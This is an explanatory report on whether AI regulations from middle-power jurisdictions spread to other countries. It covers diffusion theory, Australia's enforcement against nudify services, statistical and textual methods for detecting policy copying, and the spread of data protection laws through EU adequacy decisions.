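# Do AI rules made by small and middle-sized jurisdictions spread to other countries?

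## What counts as a rule spreading, and which jurisdictions are at issue

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. For nearly every other government, regulating AI therefore means regulating AI made by foreign companies. Many have still written rules, including statutes, data protection laws, codes for online platforms and guidance for banks. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of policy affects the choices of others, and they have studied it in pension reform, tax cuts, investment treaties and smoking bans. AI rules can also spread through companies that follow a rule in places where it does not bind them.

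An Australian case shows the possibilities. "Nudify" services use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. In September 2025 eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, formally warned a UK-based company that its nudify services let users create child sexual exploitation material, in breach of an industry standard under Australia's Online Safety Act. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. By November the company had blocked Australian users, eSafety reported. Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models for others to download, had also changed its terms of service after warnings from the regulator.

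The nudify company avoided the rule by giving up its Australian visitors, and eSafety mentioned no change for users elsewhere. In contrast, Hugging Face's new terms require all account holders, wherever they live, to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This counts as spread in practice, since a developer in Brazil now works under a condition that began with an Australian regulator. Avoidance can also be temporary. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* records that the original services returned to Australia under new owners and with age checks.

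A rule can also spread in law, when other governments adopt a similar one. The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which criminalises nudification tools, became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). About a week later, the EU's legislators provisionally agreed on a ban, as Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates the ban's entry into force to 27 July. Australia acted first, which is consistent with copying but doesn't show that anyone in London or Brussels took the idea from it. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU text through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived "a lacuna in the law". This is a domestic reason, but it doesn't rule out foreign influence, since legislators seldom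 list their influences. The rules also differ in kind: Australia's standard obliges companies to take meaningful steps against the material, and its closest match abroad is the part of the EU ban that covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures.

### Diffusion and convergence

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) give the standard definition of diffusion in their introduction to a journal issue on the spread of free markets and democracy. Diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The influence may pass through international organisations or private bodies. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides independently, based on its own economy, parties and institutions. A claim of diffusion therefore requires evidence that domestic conditions alone do not predict which governments adopt a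 policy and when.

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time, and measure its degree by how far the standard deviation between countries falls. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, and Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, both stress that convergence is an outcome, whereas diffusion is a process. Each can happen without the other. If cheap image generators reach many countries at about the same time, their governments may adopt similar bans without looking abroad, which Holzinger and Knill call independent problem-solving. Conversely, a few countries can copy one another in adopting a position far from everyone else's, which makes policies more varied overall. Holzinger and Knill also distinguish harmonisation, in which states comply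 with international or supranational law that already binds them. France applies the EU's AI Act because EU law requires it to, so it does not count as having copied the Act.

Policies can spread as principles or as models, a distinction Gilardi borrows from the political scientist Kurt Weyland. A principle gives a general direction and leaves the design open, while a model is one complete design. Chile's privatised pensions were a model, which other governments could adopt with few changes. Universal health coverage was a principle, and the reforms it prompted varied far more. Copied models leave better evidence, though few cases are as easy to identify as Venezuela's copy of Mexico's blacklist of tax havens. The Venezuelan text still referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, and Venezuela blacklisted itself because Mexico's list had included it.

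### Four channels

Simmons and colleagues sort the ways in which one government's choice can affect another's into learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

A government learns when it adopts a rule because it judged the rule's results elsewhere to be good. In the simplest version, officials start with a guess about what a policy will do and revise it as evidence arrives from abroad, though the revised guess may be no more accurate. Chile's 1981 pension reform won admirers across Latin America partly because savings rose after it, but Gilardi notes that the rise later turned out to have mainly other causes. If governments are learning, measurable success should come before adoption, and fewer governments should adopt policies that disappointed elsewhere. Swiss smoking bans fit this pattern. Italy banned smoking in bars and restaurants with surprisingly little trouble, and Ticino, the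 Italian-speaking canton on the border, was then the first in Switzerland to do the same. AI rules are harder to judge this way because a rule needs some years in force before it has results to study.

Competition means adopting a rule to avoid losing investment, trade or talent to jurisdictions that already have it. Simmons and colleagues point out that the pressure is just as strong when investors merely believe that a policy creates better conditions, even if it doesn't. If competition is at work, we would expect countries to adopt a rule after their direct rivals do. In research on investment treaties that Gilardi summarises, a country that mainly exported coffee to Europe became more likely to sign when other countries selling coffee there had signed, but not when countries selling steel to North America had. Figures for general openness to trade miss this because they do not identify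 the rivals. Competition can raise standards as well as lower them. After California tightened its car emission rules, manufacturers that had paid to meet them had an interest in their home governments raising standards too.

Under emulation, a government adopts a rule because respected peers have it, whatever its results. The rule should then spread between countries linked by language, religion, history or professional contact, and it should reach governments that cannot implement it. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of international labour treaties on welfare rights, which found that many countries ratified the treaties but that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Gilardi argues that the burden of proof also shifts as more countries adopt a rule, from supporters, who at first have to explain why their country needs it, to opponents,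 who later have to explain why their country should not have it. Emulation is the hardest of the four channels to identify, because the usual measure, the number of earlier adopters, would also rise under learning or competition.

Coercion occurs when a government adopts or drops a rule because a stronger state or body attaches a penalty or a reward to it. The textbook case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends on condition that the borrower changes its policies. To establish coercion, Simmons and colleagues require an identified coercer, evidence that it wanted the policy, and a channel through which it reached the weaker party. Adoption should then cluster among the countries most dependent on the coercer. The evidence is mixed. One estimate in Gilardi's review attributes about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among countries then moving away from communism to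 the prospect of EU membership, whereas studies of Latin America found that World Bank pressure could not explain pension reform there. Gilardi would prefer to exclude coercion from diffusion, since the influence comes from a stronger body rather than an equal, but includes it because much of the literature does. It is hard to exclude when studying middle powers, because stronger states and bodies often put pressure on them, which can remove a rule as well as impose one.

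The channels are hard to separate in practice. The IMF attaches conditions to its loans, but finance ministries may also follow its economists' advice out of respect, and when a government learns from only one or two vivid foreign examples, it comes close to imitation. Several channels can also operate at once. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) found evidence of all four in the antismoking rules that the 675 largest US cities adopted between 1975 and 2000.

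The bans on nudify services illustrate these tests. If Britain learned from Australia, we would expect ministers to have cited what happened there after the services withdrew. If Britain was emulating its allies, we would expect ministers to have mentioned in speeches the allies that had already acted. Competition explains little, because a country is unlikely to lose investors for lacking a nudify ban. Coercion would require a stronger state that could make a credible threat.

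### Which jurisdictions

A jurisdiction here is any country, region or zone that makes and enforces its own law. This section concerns middle powers, a term that international relations scholars use loosely and disagree about. To decide which states qualify, they weigh some mixture of economic and military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies and how a state's diplomats describe it.

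Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, instead define AI middle powers by their position. A middle power currently hosts no frontier developer, a company that trains models at the leading edge, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy those models. The dividing line is 10^26 computing operations used in training, a figure taken from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues applied it to published estimates as of 30 July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but both fall below the line. The United Kingdom counts as a middle power even though Google DeepMind has its head office in London, presumably because the parent company is American.

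Five of their twenty jurisdictions are European (the EU itself, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), four are in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile), three are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), two are in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates) and six are in the Asia-Pacific (India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Australia). Earlier writers on AI governance had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. That usage would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the whole group. All twenty have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. One weakness of the definition is that a single very large training run in Seoul or Paris would take South Korea or France out of the group, even if the country's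 laws and market stayed the same.

The EU meets this definition, but this report treats it as a contrast. Its single market gives foreign companies a reason to comply that Chile or Kenya cannot offer, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the result the Brussels effect. Counting EU rules as middle-power rules would exaggerate how far other middle powers' rules spread. Member states still count for the rules they write themselves. The report also treats California as a contrast, because several frontier developers have their headquarters there and its legislature can regulate them as local companies.

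Jurisdictions that are not countries also count. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a zone with its own data protection commissioner, issued regulations in 2023 that contain the only binding provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found in the Emirates. Both make their own law, and neither hosts a frontier developer. Rules can also spread from a smaller jurisdiction to the larger one that contains it. After the canton of Ticino banned smoking in bars, other cantons followed, and the Swiss federal government eventually set a national minimum rule.

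### Rules on developing a model and rules on deploying one

A development rule governs how a company trains, tests or documents a model before releasing it. A deployment rule governs what happens afterwards, when someone sells a product built on the model or uses it on the public. This distinction is roughly the one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, draws between a model and a system. A model's parameters (the numbers it acquires in training) are fixed once training ends, and a system adds the components needed to run the model. Schwab and colleagues explain that obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can fall on the business that installs or operates it.

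The best-known development rule is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on its developer. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions, on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with an amount of computation between the two thresholds can therefore be subject to the extra duties in the EU but not to Korea's. The Australian standard in the nudify case is a deployment rule because it bound the company offering the service, regardless of who had trained the underlying model.

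Some harms originate in a model's development but appear in its deployment. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, yet people may generate the images wherever the model is available. A company can often satisfy a deployment rule with a local fix, such as blocking Australian visitors. A development rule applies to the one model that the company sells everywhere, so complying in one country may mean changing the model for all of them. But a middle power has no frontier developer at home to inspect, so it has to attach the duty to sales in its market, and the developer may decide not to sell there. If the duty depends on where training takes place, the developer can train somewhere else.

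Anton Leicht, a critic of attempts by middle powers to constrain frontier developers, argues that these countries would do better to govern deployment. By Schwab and colleagues' count, most already do, since almost no rule outside the EU and South Korea applies to a model before its release. The Hugging Face case shows that governing deployment and constraining developers are not always separate. Hugging Face did not run the nudify services, and eSafety approached it as a host that acts as gatekeeper between the people who make models and the people who download them. The change Hugging Face made affected the people who upload models.

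## How researchers tell spread from coincidence

Nudify rules appeared first in Australia and then in Britain and the EU. That sequence would look the same whether officials had copied Australia, reacted separately to the same technology, or taken up one proposal that campaigners brought to each of them. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare separate reactions to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, which people do without needing to see a neighbour do it first.

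Common sources are easy to find among AI bills in US states. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union, compares AI bills with two model bills, one from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation, and one associated with Workday, which sells software for managing staff. A handful of bills each year from 2023 to 2025 resembled the Lawyers' Committee text, while bills resembling the Workday text became much rarer in 2025. Two states whose bills both resemble the Workday text may have drawn on it without either copying the other.

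To separate copying from these alternatives, researchers examine when each government acted, what its text contains and how officials drafted it.

### The yearly chance of adoption

Event history analysis studies when countries adopt a rule, using mathematics similar to what medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The researcher builds a table with one row for each country in each year. A row holds a 1 if the country adopted the rule that year and a 0 if it still had no rule. A country has no rows after the year it adopts the rule, because it can no longer adopt it for the first time.

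The researcher then estimates p, the chance that a country still without the rule adopts it in a given year. Many studies work with the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the other numbers do. For country i in year t:

log odds(i, t) = a(t) + b · X(i, t) + c · Σⱼ w(i, j) · Y(j, t − 1)

X is the country's domestic traits, such as its income or governing party, and b is how much they matter. Y is 1 if another country, j, had the rule by the end of the previous year and 0 if it did not. The weight w is the importance the researcher assigns to j's example for country i, and the sum adds up the weights of all earlier adopters. The number c measures how strongly earlier adopters affect the odds after allowing for domestic traits. If c is indistinguishable from zero, the researcher cannot reject the null hypothesis that each government decided alone. The baseline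 a(t) can rise or fall for every country at once.

The choice of weights determines which channel the test can detect. To test for competition, researchers give large weights to pairs of countries that sell similar goods to the same buyers. To test for emulation, they give large weights to pairs that share a legal tradition, a language or membership of an organisation. Testing for learning also requires a measure of how well the rule worked, so that a success abroad counts for more than a failure. Coercion fits poorly into a weighted sum of other countries' rules, because the pressure comes from one strong state or lender whether or not it has the rule itself. Researchers usually measure coercion with a separate variable, such as a country's dependence on that lender's loans.

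In this invented example, Country A has a 5% chance of adopting an AI rule in any year while none of its trade rivals has one. Rival B accounts for half of the competition A's exporters face, C for 30% and D for 20%, and c equals 2. When B adopts the rule, the weighted sum becomes 0.5 and A's log odds rise by 1. Its odds go from 0.053 to 0.143, which makes its yearly chance about 12.5%. If C follows, the sum becomes 0.8 and the chance rises to about 21%. Now suppose instead that A follows countries with its own legal tradition, and that only D shares it. With those weights, A's chance stays at 5% until D adopts the rule, even if B and C already have. The researcher fits both versions to the records of many countries and checks which better predicts when countries adopted the rule.

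One country's history can't show whether a rule spread from abroad. If A has a 5% chance of adopting the rule each year without foreign influence, it has about a 23% chance of adopting it within five years. If strong foreign influence raises the yearly chance to 12.5%, the five-year chance is about 49%, so A is still about as likely as not to do nothing.

The baseline accounts for shocks that reach every country in the same year, such as the release of a cheap image generator, but not for shocks that reach only some countries. If a deepfake scandal dominates the news in English-speaking countries and their governments legislate soon afterwards, a model that weights countries by shared language will show emulation even though each government acted on its own.

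### Antismoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tested all four channels in one analysis of this kind. They tracked three kinds of law from 1975 to 2000 in every US city that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and rules that make it harder for minors to get cigarettes. This gave about 34,000 observations, one per city per year for each kind of law the city had not yet adopted. Cities adopted a law in about 1.5% of these, or roughly 500 cases. The controls included each city's population, income, education and form of government, along with its state's smoking rate, tobacco farming and lobbyists.

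They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under the same kind of local law. A rise of ten percentage points was associated with 49% higher odds that a city would adopt the law too. For competition, they measured the risk that smokers would take their business to a nearby town by dividing the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population. If neither has the law, a small town beside a city five times its size scores 5, while the city scores 0.2. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 33% lower odds of adoption.

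The imitation measure was whether the nearest bigger city in the state had already adopted the law, which roughly tripled a city's odds of adopting it. Coercion came from state governments. A state law of the same kind reduced those odds by 26%, and one that also barred cities from passing their own reduced them by 94%. The tobacco industry had lobbied for these bans on local laws because it was losing to local campaigners.

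Those figures come from testing each channel separately. When Shipan and Volden put all the channels into a single model, the coercion effects held, but the learning effect shrank by about a fifth, the competition effect by a quarter and the imitation effect by more than half. Much of what had looked like imitation of a bigger neighbour was learning from cities across the state, including that neighbour.

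They also checked how long each influence lasted by rerunning the model with measures two years out of date. The imitation effect fell by nearly half and only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance, while learning and competition kept more than three quarters of their strength. The theory predicts this difference. A council that wants to resemble its big neighbour acts quickly or moves on, but evidence about a law's effects stays useful, and a restaurant across the boundary keeps drawing smokers for as long as the rules differ.

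City size mattered for every channel except coercion. Imitation was stronger in small cities: a law in the nearest bigger city raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 and by 34% in a city of 500,000, with no effect at about 1.2 million. Competition also mattered more in small cities. A neighbour of equal size without the law lowered the odds by about 4% for a city of 50,000 and had no effect once each city had 147,000 residents. Larger cities learned more from others. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under such laws raised the odds by 4.7% in a city of 500,000, compared with 3.2% in a city of 50,000, a difference Shipan and Volden attribute to larger and more professional city governments. A country with only a few officials working on AI might likewise be more inclined to imitate, though the analogy is loose because these cities shared a language,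 a constitution and, within each state, a legislature.

The learning measure is the weakest part of the design because it measures the opportunity to learn, not whether the laws worked. Shipan and Volden defend this shortcut by arguing that cities seldom repealed antismoking laws and that health researchers found them effective. There is not yet comparable evidence for most AI rules.

### Why the channels are hard to separate

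Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on diffusion published between 1990 and 2012 and recorded how researchers had measured learning, emulation and competition. The table shows how often researchers used each measure for each channel.

| Measure | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network, such as selling to the same buyers | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic closeness | 10 | 11 | 3 |
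| Membership of the same organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of earlier adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only a policy's success points clearly to one channel, learning, and even so three studies used it to measure emulation. If countries tend to adopt a privacy law after their main trading partners do, exporters may have pressed for the same terms as their rivals, or trade negotiators may have heard how well the law was working. Geographic closeness is even less informative, because neighbours trade with each other, read each other's newspapers and often share a legal history. Maggetti and Gilardi compared articles published before and after 2008 and found that researchers had become somewhat more consistent in how they measured learning and competition, but not emulation.

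They accept that these statistical models can reliably show that governments influence one another, but call them "quite blunt" at identifying how. They advise researchers to measure one channel well instead of including several poor measures in one study. Shipan and Volden's design goes against that advice, though their two-year test gives some independent support to the claim that their measures capture different things.

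### Comparing the texts

Wording can reveal where a law came from. Software can score how much vocabulary two laws share or find matching passages, or researchers can read each document and mark which ideas it contains. Long identical passages rarely arise by chance, and a Venezuelan blacklist that mentions the Mexican legislature is hard to explain except by copying. But matching passages don't show which government copied the other unless the dates are clear, and both may have worked from the same model bill. If a government borrows an idea and its own drafters write it up in another language, the two laws may share no wording. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), on the lists governments publish of the AI systems they use, makes the related point that diffusion need not produce uniform results.

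Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the full text of more than 600 AI bills from the 50 US states. Much of the similarity arose within states, as legislators reintroduced bills in later sessions or filed duplicates in the same session. Bills from different states often shared rhetoric, but relatively little text passed from one state to another across sessions. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper, also found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions. Drafters can easily take a definition from a standards body or an international organisation, so a shared definition is weak evidence that one state followed another.

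Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, compared ideas instead of words. They looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories, found them in 95, and analysed 74 documents they could obtain in English, including updated versions. They also analysed regional strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They listed the goals, approaches and principles in these texts, then marked each item as present or absent in each strategy and copied out the passage that supported the mark.

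Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national research and 68 include ethical use of AI. Only 23 include human rights among their goals, 15 include national security, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Near-unanimity about ethical AI is weak evidence of copying, because a government that had never read a foreign strategy would probably promise ethical AI too. Agreement on an unusual commitment would be stronger evidence.

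The evidence on timing is weaker. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the strategies converged faster after 2020, but they charted how many strategies contained each item each year, which depends on how many strategies came out that year. They acknowledge that 2019 looks exaggerated because 18 of the 74 strategies date from that year. Using percentages would not help much, because only three strategies date from 2017. They say their study shows what converged and when, and they leave the causes to later research.

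African Union member states' AI strategies match the Union's more closely than national strategies match the regional one in either of the other two groups. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise used the Union's strategy as a blueprint. But the match would be just as close if the Union's staff had assembled its strategy from what members had already written. Comparing the members' strategies written before the Union's with those written after it would help distinguish these explanations.

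The same caution applies to groupings made by software. Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures* describes a sorting of national strategies into four types that puts China and Scotland together, and it is hard to see which would have copied the other. An opinion article, Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, treats the World Bank's central place among developing countries' AI documents, and the similarity between Spain's documents and Latin America's, as signs of learning and emulation. The World Bank's position could equally reflect a common adviser or loan conditions. The similarity between Spain and Latin America is at least the sort of tie that emulation would predict, since most of these countries share a language.

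### Following a law through its drafting

Researchers using process tracing follow one decision from the first proposal to the final vote, looking for the steps that each channel requires. They read consultation papers, successive drafts, committee transcripts and ministers' briefings, and interview the people who wrote them. If officials learned from abroad, they should have looked at results there before settling on the rule. If a stronger state coerced them, a threat or an offer should come before the change of course. Some evidence would almost settle the question, such as an early draft with the foreign law's section numbers in the margin. Other evidence can only rule out an explanation. For example, copying is ruled out if nobody involved in drafting the law had heard of the foreign one.

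The method can show both the direction and the channel of influence, so it suits questions about a single provision, such as where South Korea's compute threshold came from. But its findings about one country may not hold for another. It also depends on records that governments may keep closed for decades and on testimony from people with reasons to slant it. A minister may mention Australia to make a bill they have already decided on look safe, or leave Australia out to take the credit. Researchers also tend to choose well-known cases of copying, so they learn less about governments that studied a foreign law and decided against it.

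On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law that requires AI laboratories to have an independent auditor check their safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) nevertheless describes the law as the third in what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set. Comparing the texts alone might miss the link, because the Illinois law's most distinctive requirement is missing from the others. Drafts, correspondence and interviews with the bills' sponsors could confirm whether anyone coordinated the laws and who did.

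### Too few AI laws, and too recent

Well over a hundred countries have data privacy laws, which is enough for statistical tests, but broad AI statutes are much rarer. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru as the country with laws that echo the EU's AI Act and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The EU's 27 member states can't enlarge the sample, because the Act already binds them. An event history table for AI statutes would therefore record almost no adoptions.

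In another invented example, ten countries have a close trade rival with an AI statute and ten do not. Three countries in the first group and one in the second adopt their own statute. The adoption rate is three times as high in the first group, which looks like influence, but if rivals made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 29% of the time.

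US states offer the closest thing to a real test of whether AI rules spread, but studies of them disagree. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, uses an event history analysis of data up to 2022, when states had enacted only 27 of 181 AI bills. High unemployment and inflation made adoption less likely. Earlier adoption by a neighbouring or politically similar state made no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence against spread, because the analysis fitted 15 explanatory variables to at most 27 adoptions. It estimated that a neighbour's law multiplied a state's odds of adoption by about 2.4, but the margin of error runs from less than half to fifteen times the original odds.

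Later data suggest the opposite. In UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, university researchers count 1,116 state AI bills between 2020 and 2025, of which 175 became law. Their preliminary finding is that AI laws enacted in neighbouring states significantly predict a state's own. This result is better founded than the earlier one because it rests on more laws, and because the researchers removed nearly 400 bills unrelated to AI from the national database. They describe the pattern as keeping up with the neighbours, which would be emulation. But a shared border cannot establish emulation, for the reasons Maggetti and Gilardi give. Legislators worried about losing technology firms to the next state would behave in much the same way.

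More adoptions will come with time, but while the laws are still new, a government can learn little from them beyond whether the bill passed without driving companies away or costing its sponsors their seats. Gilardi's earlier work, which he and Maggetti cite, found that under some circumstances policymakers were more likely to copy reforms that had helped the politicians who enacted them win re-election.

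## Data protection laws and the reward of access to European data

AI statutes are too few and too recent to show much about whether countries copy each other's rules, but data protection laws have had more than fifty years to spread, and most countries now have one. They also cover a similar subject, since they regulate what organisations may do with information about people once computers can process it.

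### From Hesse to the GDPR

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in October 1970, as public offices were moving their records onto computers. The act covered only the state's own administration and created an independent commissioner, whom the state parliament elects for the length of its own term, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*. Sweden followed in 1973 and the neighbouring state of Rhineland-Palatinate in 1974, according to *Gratulation nach Hessen* (2020) by Rhineland-Palatinate's regulator, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz.

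Sweden's Data Act applied to businesses too. *The Data Act 1973* (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, 1996) is an English text of the version in force from 1989. Under that version, anyone keeping personal records on a computer, other than for private use, needed a licence from the Data Inspection Board, a public regulator. They needed separate permission to record sensitive facts such as health, religion or a criminal record, or to record people who were not their members, employees or customers. The Board granted permission if it saw no reason to expect "undue encroachment upon the privacy of registered persons". It could attach conditions, inspect premises and, as a last resort, forbid an organisation to keep a file. Anyone who kept a file without a licence risked up to a year in prison.

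Later European law kept most of the Swedish act but not the licence.

| Swedish Data Act | What became of it in EU law |
|---|---|
| Licence for every computer file | Dropped. The 1995 directive generally required organisations to notify a regulator instead, and the GDPR ended that general duty |
| Up-to-date list of an organisation's files | Became a duty to keep records of how the organisation uses data |
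| Only data that fit the file's stated purpose | Kept |
| Free answer to anyone asking what a file holds on them | Kept |
| Deletion of data no longer needed | Kept |
| Extra protection for sensitive facts | Kept |
| Permission to send data abroad | Became a general rule on which countries protect data well enough |

Licensing suited a time when few organisations had computers, but it became impractical once small firms kept their customer lists on computers. Some neighbouring countries copied it, and Norway's 1978 law also required licences. The international texts that followed did not include a licensing requirement.

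The most important of these was Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The treaty requires its members to write common data protection principles into their own law, and states outside Europe can join. In 1980 the OECD issued non-binding privacy guidelines with similar principles.

Convention 108 also gave countries a practical reason to join, because members could get freer access to Swedish data. By 1989 a Swedish organisation needed the Board's permission to send personal data abroad for computer processing, unless the destination country had joined the treaty. The EU later offered a similar reward with a far larger market.

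The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to align their data protection laws and restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, traces the EU's preference for one general law covering both public and private bodies to the 1970s, when member states' differing rules were a problem within Europe. The drafters did not design the law as a model for other continents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, applies directly in every member state and lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

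### What the count of laws shows

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, who has counted these laws for years, found in *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) that 172 countries had one by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

These averages understate the change in pace because fewer countries are now left without a law. If about 200 countries could pass one, the rate of about one adoption a year in the 1970s meant that each country without a law had a yearly chance of about 0.5% of passing one. On the same assumption, an average of about 40 countries have lacked a law since 2020, so 5.4 adoptions a year means a chance of about 13%. This rise is consistent with diffusion, but also with countries reacting separately as computers and online trade reached poorer countries.

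The GDPR can't account for most of the countries with data protection laws, because Greenleaf had already counted 120 by early 2017, more than a year before the GDPR took effect. Its influence is clearer in recent laws. Twelve more countries passed one between the start of 2021 and mid-March 2022, and Greenleaf (2022), in *Now 157 Countries*, judged that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of these laws.

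The total also depends on the definition. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body, counted 144 countries with data protection laws at about the same time as Greenleaf counted 172 (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). The IAPP later counted data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). New laws can hardly explain an increase of 35, so the IAPP probably widened its definition.

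A count of data protection laws doesn't measure how similar they are or whether anyone enforces them. By 2023 there were 162 national laws with broadly similar aims but widely differing scope, rights and duties, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *162 national data privacy laws and 20 Bills*. Simpson reports that Ecuador and Indonesia only recently introduced agencies to enforce privacy statutes they already had. The count also leaves out amendments, which Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, now considers more important than first-time laws. For example, Albania replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 with one that explicitly states that it aligns with the GDPR, according to CEPA. Greenleaf's series had already counted Albania as an adopter for 16 years.

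### How an adequacy decision works

Under EU law, a company needs a legal basis to send personal data out of the bloc. It can sign standard contractual clauses, a template contract that binds the foreign recipient to European rules. A multinational can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which cover transfers within the group and need approval from European regulators. For occasional transfers, the company can ask each person for consent. It can also avoid the requirement by keeping the data in European data centres. The contracts cost money to draft and audit, which burdens small firms most.

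An adequacy decision removes these costs for a whole country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the country's privacy law, its courts, its regulator's independence, its treaty commitments and its intelligence agencies' access to data. Since a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the country's protection has had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The Commission then publishes a draft decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. Once the Commission adopts the decision, companies can send data to that country almost as if it were inside the EU. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it, and the Court can annul it.

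Between 2000 and 2021 the Commission recognised 15 states or territories, including several very small ones such as Andorra, Guernsey and the Faroe Islands. Greenleaf counted 145 countries with privacy laws at the start of 2021. About 30 were in the European Economic Area and did not need recognition, so roughly one in eight of the rest had it. The prospect of access to European data may have encouraged many governments to legislate, but few have gained access through recognition.

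Countries have taken different routes to EU recognition that their data protection is adequate. Argentina passed a law on the European model in 2000, and the Commission recognised it in 2003. New Zealand already had a privacy law, but only its citizens, its residents and people in the country could ask to see their records. In 2010 Parliament lifted that restriction and let the Privacy Commissioner stop companies from passing foreign data on to countries with weak protection. The EU recognised New Zealand in December 2012. Japan created an independent regulator and restricted onward transfers in a 2015 reform. Before the EU recognised it in 2019, Japan also adopted supplementary rules that bind Japanese companies only when they handle data from the EU. For example, companies must treat trade union membership in that data as sensitive, even where Japanese law does not give Japanese customers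 the same protection.

The United States never passed a general federal privacy law. Instead, the Commission accepted a scheme called Safe Harbor in 2000, under which American companies certified that they followed seven privacy principles. The Court struck it down in 2015 because it did not sufficiently limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. A stricter successor, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to 2020, when the Court struck it down too. About 5,300 companies had joined it.

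### Does adequacy increase trade?

Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, tested whether this status brings more trade. They used a gravity model, which economists named after Newton's law because trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. In simplified form:

exports(o, d, t) = exp[ β · A(o, d, t) + γ · Z(o, d, t) + a(o, t) + b(d, t) + c(o, d) + g(o, d) · t ]

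The exporting country is o, the destination is d and the year is t. A is 1 if an adequacy decision covers the pair that year and 0 otherwise. Z holds other agreements between the two countries, such as trade deals. The terms a and b account for everything about each country in that year, including its income, and c accounts for whatever stays constant between the pair, such as distance and language. The term g lets trade between each pair grow at its own steady rate, in case the EU tends to recognise countries whose digital trade with it is already rising. β therefore measures only how far trade departs from the pair's own trend when a decision is in force.

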